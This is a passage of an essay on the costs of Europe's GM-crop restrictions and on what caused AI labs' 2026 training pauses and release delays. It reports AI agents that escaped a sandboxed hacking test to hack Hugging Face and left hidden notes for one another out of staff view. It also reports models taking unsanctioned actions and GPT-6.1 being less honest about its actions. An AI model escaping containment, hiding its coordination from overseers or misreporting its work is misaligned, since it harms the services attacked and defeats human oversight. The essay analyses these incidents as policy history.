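Another reader complained that Europe's restrictions on GM crops were a mistake and that the study should have said so. Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too strictly, but had set out to ask only whether the protests worked.

### What the restrictions may have cost

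Most scientists who have reviewed the evidence think that the GM crops on sale are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The US National Academies of Sciences reached that conclusion in 2016, but also found no clear sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had on average cut pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%. The benefits varied widely, and weeds have become resistant to the herbicides used on some GM crops.

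Critics say Europe gave up similar gains. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that wider use of GM crops in the EU could prevent greenhouse gas emissions equal to 7.5% of EU farm emissions. They assumed that higher European yields would stop farmers elsewhere from clearing land, which accounts for much of the estimated reduction.

The most serious accusation against the movement is that it delayed golden rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of ten years of delay. More than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 asking Greenpeace to stop opposing the rice. But the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover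 argued that year that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not yet produced a variety that yielded well enough. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024 after Greenpeace and local groups filed a petition. Opponents are therefore much more clearly responsible for the recent delay than for the first ten years.

In 2002 Zambia's government refused GM maize as food aid while more than two million people needed food. Officials cited health concerns and also feared losing exports to Europe. Other aid arrived, and nobody has produced a reliable count of deaths caused by the refusal.

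### Gene-edited plants

The EU is now relaxing its rules for newer methods. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, but the EU has so far treated every plant made this way as a GM organism. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, a new regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like ordinary plants, though their seed must carry a label. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

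Parliament and the member states adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026, and it will apply from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says the old GM rules still cover gene-edited plants until then. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) reports that category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, a limit Parliament requested. Companies can patent gene-edited plants, with some safeguards for farmers.

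Slovakia is challenging the regulation in court, and the German organic breeding association Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others have brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026) reports that farm groups fear the change could affect breeding that is officially free of genetic engineering. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, accepts in *Review 606* that the industry has won looser rules for new methods but has not managed to remove the restrictions on older GM crops.

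Those restrictions have lasted more than twenty years, long after the protests faded, but the movement could not extend them to all later methods. AI laws could become outdated faster. The EU and California both use thresholds for training computation to decide which models face their strictest rules. If better algorithms let a lab build an equally dangerous model with less computation, the model could fall below the threshold without any change to the law.

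## What caused the pauses and delays at AI labs in 2026

AI labs chose most of their 2026 halts themselves, whereas governments imposed Europe's halt on GM crops. Between July and December, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, held back models and cancelled a release. The earliest halts had more immediate causes than the public hostility to AI that was growing at the same time.

### The breach and the open letter

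Both companies had talked about slowing down before the summer. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected it of trying to generate hype. When OpenAI filed for its listing, Altman called for an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed", Semafor reported.

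On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face and other services. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking skill. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had cooperated for months before the hack and left notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

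On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The labs use "pacing" to mean slowing down without stopping. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of whom withheld their names. The total later reached 1,324, Willison noted.

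### What stopped, and for how long

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume after engineers had made it safer. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

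On 7 August OpenAI limited work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached this level, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that selected cybersecurity and business customers got it first. Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow over the next week. OpenAI had not published a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't tell how late Astra was, but it launched only 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay.

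Anthropic paused some work after incidents involving its own models in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It disclosed this on 31 August. On 14 August, it had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had probably already stopped some training when it said this.

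On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Eight weeks later the company was adding a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT's chat tab.

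On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to the model's release, but the dates ABC News gives are for pretraining.

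| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July breach |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Delay announced 7 August, release 3 September |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks for most of it |
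| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on 28 September |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Neither company stopped building stronger models. On 8 September, eleven days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, progress that used to take a year takes about six months, or about seven and a half with a six-week delay.

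### The events of September

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

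By 12 September OpenAI had decided to delay its stock market listing (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Amodei published the industry's most detailed plan for slowing down. He wanted frontier labs to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate with one another, helped by the United States and other democracies. Those governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states, including China. Altman also supported a slower pace, saying AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

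### Safety incidents and test results

If incidents and tests caused the halts, each halt should have started soon after a bad result, covered the work that went wrong, and ended when the company had fixed the problem. OpenAI's summer halts fit this pattern well. The company restricted its models' access to code and the internet right after its agents had misused both, and restarted its largest run once new security rules were in place. In its safety framework, OpenAI had committed to pause development of any model that reached the Critical level, which explains why it held Astra back in August.

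OpenAI also tested Astra for the behaviour behind the breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI named the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had become worse, so test results are the best-documented cause of its cancellation.

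The company told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a post that day it named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the breach had started a broader change in how the labs thought about safety.

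Incidents do not explain every decision. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company, but Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei said Anthropic's November delay was not a response to any specific incident. A lab's response to a bad result also seems to depend on its rules and its leaders' beliefs.

### Pressure from employees

The open letter is weak evidence that employees forced the halts. If they had, the halts should have followed protests or threats to leave, and gone furthest where staff were unhappiest. The letter came too late to cause OpenAI's first halt, and its signatories addressed their request to the government and did not ask their employers to stop anything. It also showed little conflict between staff and management. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic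 both endorsed the letter within hours, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Nolan reported that some people in the industry nevertheless credited the letter with the August pauses. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to keep its largest run on hold for longer, or to be more open about the pause. OpenAI did adopt the letter's language, describing the pause as "pacing model development".

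Resignations were probably a stronger pressure. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or its mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. That is plausible, but Freedman is an outsider, and OpenAI did not give the risk of further departures as a reason for the pause.

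Employee pressure is also hard to separate from test results, because researchers run the tests and decide how strongly to object to the results. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that ended GPT-6.1. Coxon resigned after OpenAI had released Astra and restarted its largest run, so his resignation could have influenced only the later decisions.

### Government action

The government was behind the halts in June, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI staggered GPT-5.6's release at the administration's request. The companies resumed with officials' permission. No public evidence shows a similar order behind the August pauses. The administration wanted a say in releases, but it did not want labs to train more slowly. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not.

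Officials may still have made it easier for the labs to pause. Both labs faced a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published. OpenAI could expect questions about a model as good at hacking as Astra, and a company loses less by delaying a release that officials might have delayed anyway. This is an inference from the June restrictions, because the reason OpenAI gave was safety.

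Government testers had a clearer influence. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the institute's tests was among the incidents that led Anthropic to pause training, though the government had not ordered anyone to stop.

By the time of Amodei's November essay, voters had turned on AI and data centres in the midterm elections, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A lab that expects new laws has good reason to propose its own. Amodei suggested letting a federal body decide when to pause training, and preferred this to limiting computing power because it would reward companies for building safer models. The prospect of regulation explains his proposal better than it explains Anthropic's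 delay to its own training.

### Public opinion

The labs' behaviour suggests that public opinion did not affect them directly. If it had, they should have slowed down as polls worsened, and the companies most dependent on ordinary consumers should have slowed the most. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three organisations found American opinion turning against data centres in February and March. The training pauses came only after the July breach, and OpenAI released Astra in September, when data centres were already very unpopular. Meta depends on consumers because it sells advertisers access to its billions of users, yet its chief executive was the one who resisted a coordinated slowdown.

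In August, OpenAI announced a pause, while Anthropic said it did not need one. Public opinion cannot explain the difference, because both companies faced the same public, but their rules help explain it. OpenAI's framework still required a pause at the Critical level, whereas in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public may have mattered too. Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus, while OpenAI was at an earlier stage. At the start of September, Anthropic advertised new models whose safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That same week, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work.

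Public suspicion may have affected what the companies announced more than what they did. A lab that has to stop some training anyway can gain credit by announcing it, particularly after a well-publicized breach.

### How alarm could work indirectly

Public alarm could also affect labs by encouraging staff to speak, getting politicians involved and making it easier for rivals to slow down together. Coxon's resignation is the best test of this. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's warning spread so much further partly because the fight over data centres had already made people suspicious of the industry.

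The first two effects are visible. Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported much of what Coxon said, although more than a thousand lab employees had already signed the July letter. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. None of the earlier warnings, including Leike's and Sharma's, had drawn such a quick response from both parties. But by early December, Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development.

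There is less evidence that alarm made it easier for the labs to act together. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to admit outside evaluators, but each still decided for itself when to pause, and Zuckerberg's opposition left Meta, a large competitor, outside any agreement. Amodei said he hoped Anthropic's November measures would set an example and put pressure on other labs, which suggests that he did not yet have their agreement.

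One objection is that the reaction to Coxon's post was an availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. People may also stop judging a claim for themselves when they see how many others have endorsed it. A trivial advantage, such as an early boost from a social network's algorithm, can therefore make one warning famous while an almost identical one goes unnoticed.

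The post's 100 million views are little evidence of whether Coxon was right, because a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. They also don't mean that 100 million people agreed with the post, or even saw it. But polls had shown strong opposition to data centres before Coxon resigned, so the post did not create all of the hostility. A cascade can also affect companies and politicians while it lasts, because they have to respond to visible alarm whether or not it is well founded.

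OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 twenty days after Coxon's post, and Anthropic announced its delay less than a month after the midterms. Public alarm may have made both decisions easier, but neither company said so, and OpenAI's test results would have been enough reason to cancel the model.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei's September plan called for outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this access. An evaluator who can look around a lab every day may notice problems that a company would leave out of a prepared report.

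Anthropic has at least begun to keep its promise. According to Johnson, by 30 November it had given this kind of access to METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture. METR also interviewed staff for its estimate of Anthropic's speed, which was not clearly favorable to the company.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise. It had brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face breach, but reviewing one incident is not the same as having permanent access. At either company, how useful the arrangement is will depend on what evaluators may publish and whether the company can end their access after an unwelcome finding.

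### Support for slowing and its price

Executives give up little by endorsing a letter or calling for an international agreement. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while its leaders warned about the race. OpenAI said it supported mandatory national safety requirements.

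Some of the measures cost money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It said it would not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Experts guessed that investigating the breach at Hugging Face had used another $4 million to $15 million of computing power. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before the breach and the letter, so neither can have caused that decision.

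OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is hard to explain as marketing, because the company gave up a finished model that was better than its predecessors at long tasks and writing. It announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI would normally want to show off new products at that time.

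Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise is evidence that a listed lab can slow down without losing value. Anthropic also planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train others, which would briefly limit internal deployment too.

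OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to count as a sacrifice. Waiting delays raising money from public investors, but the company had not set a date when it filed in June. It may also have preferred not to sell shares while its chief executive was warning about the technology.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions, and that labs still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

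### The evidence that would settle it

Outsiders are mostly judging these decisions from the companies' own announcements. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but said people needed a way to find out how the company had made it (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

The most useful evidence would be the dated orders that stopped each training run and the minutes of the safety groups and boards that discussed them. If OpenAI's managers ordered the July pause before the letter circulated and discussed only the breach, employee pressure could not have been the main cause. Messages about researchers threatening to resign would strengthen the case that it was. Correspondence with federal officials could reveal an informal request to delay Astra, and private polls or notes for investors could show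 whether executives were worried about the public. Computing records would show how much training had stopped.

Lawsuits or a congressional investigation could make such documents public. Embedded evaluators might provide more evidence if they can report on incidents that the public never heard about. If labs pause after those incidents as readily as they did after the Hugging Face breach, tests and incidents are probably enough by themselves to cause a pause. If a lab pauses only when a failure becomes public, it is responding at least partly to publicity.
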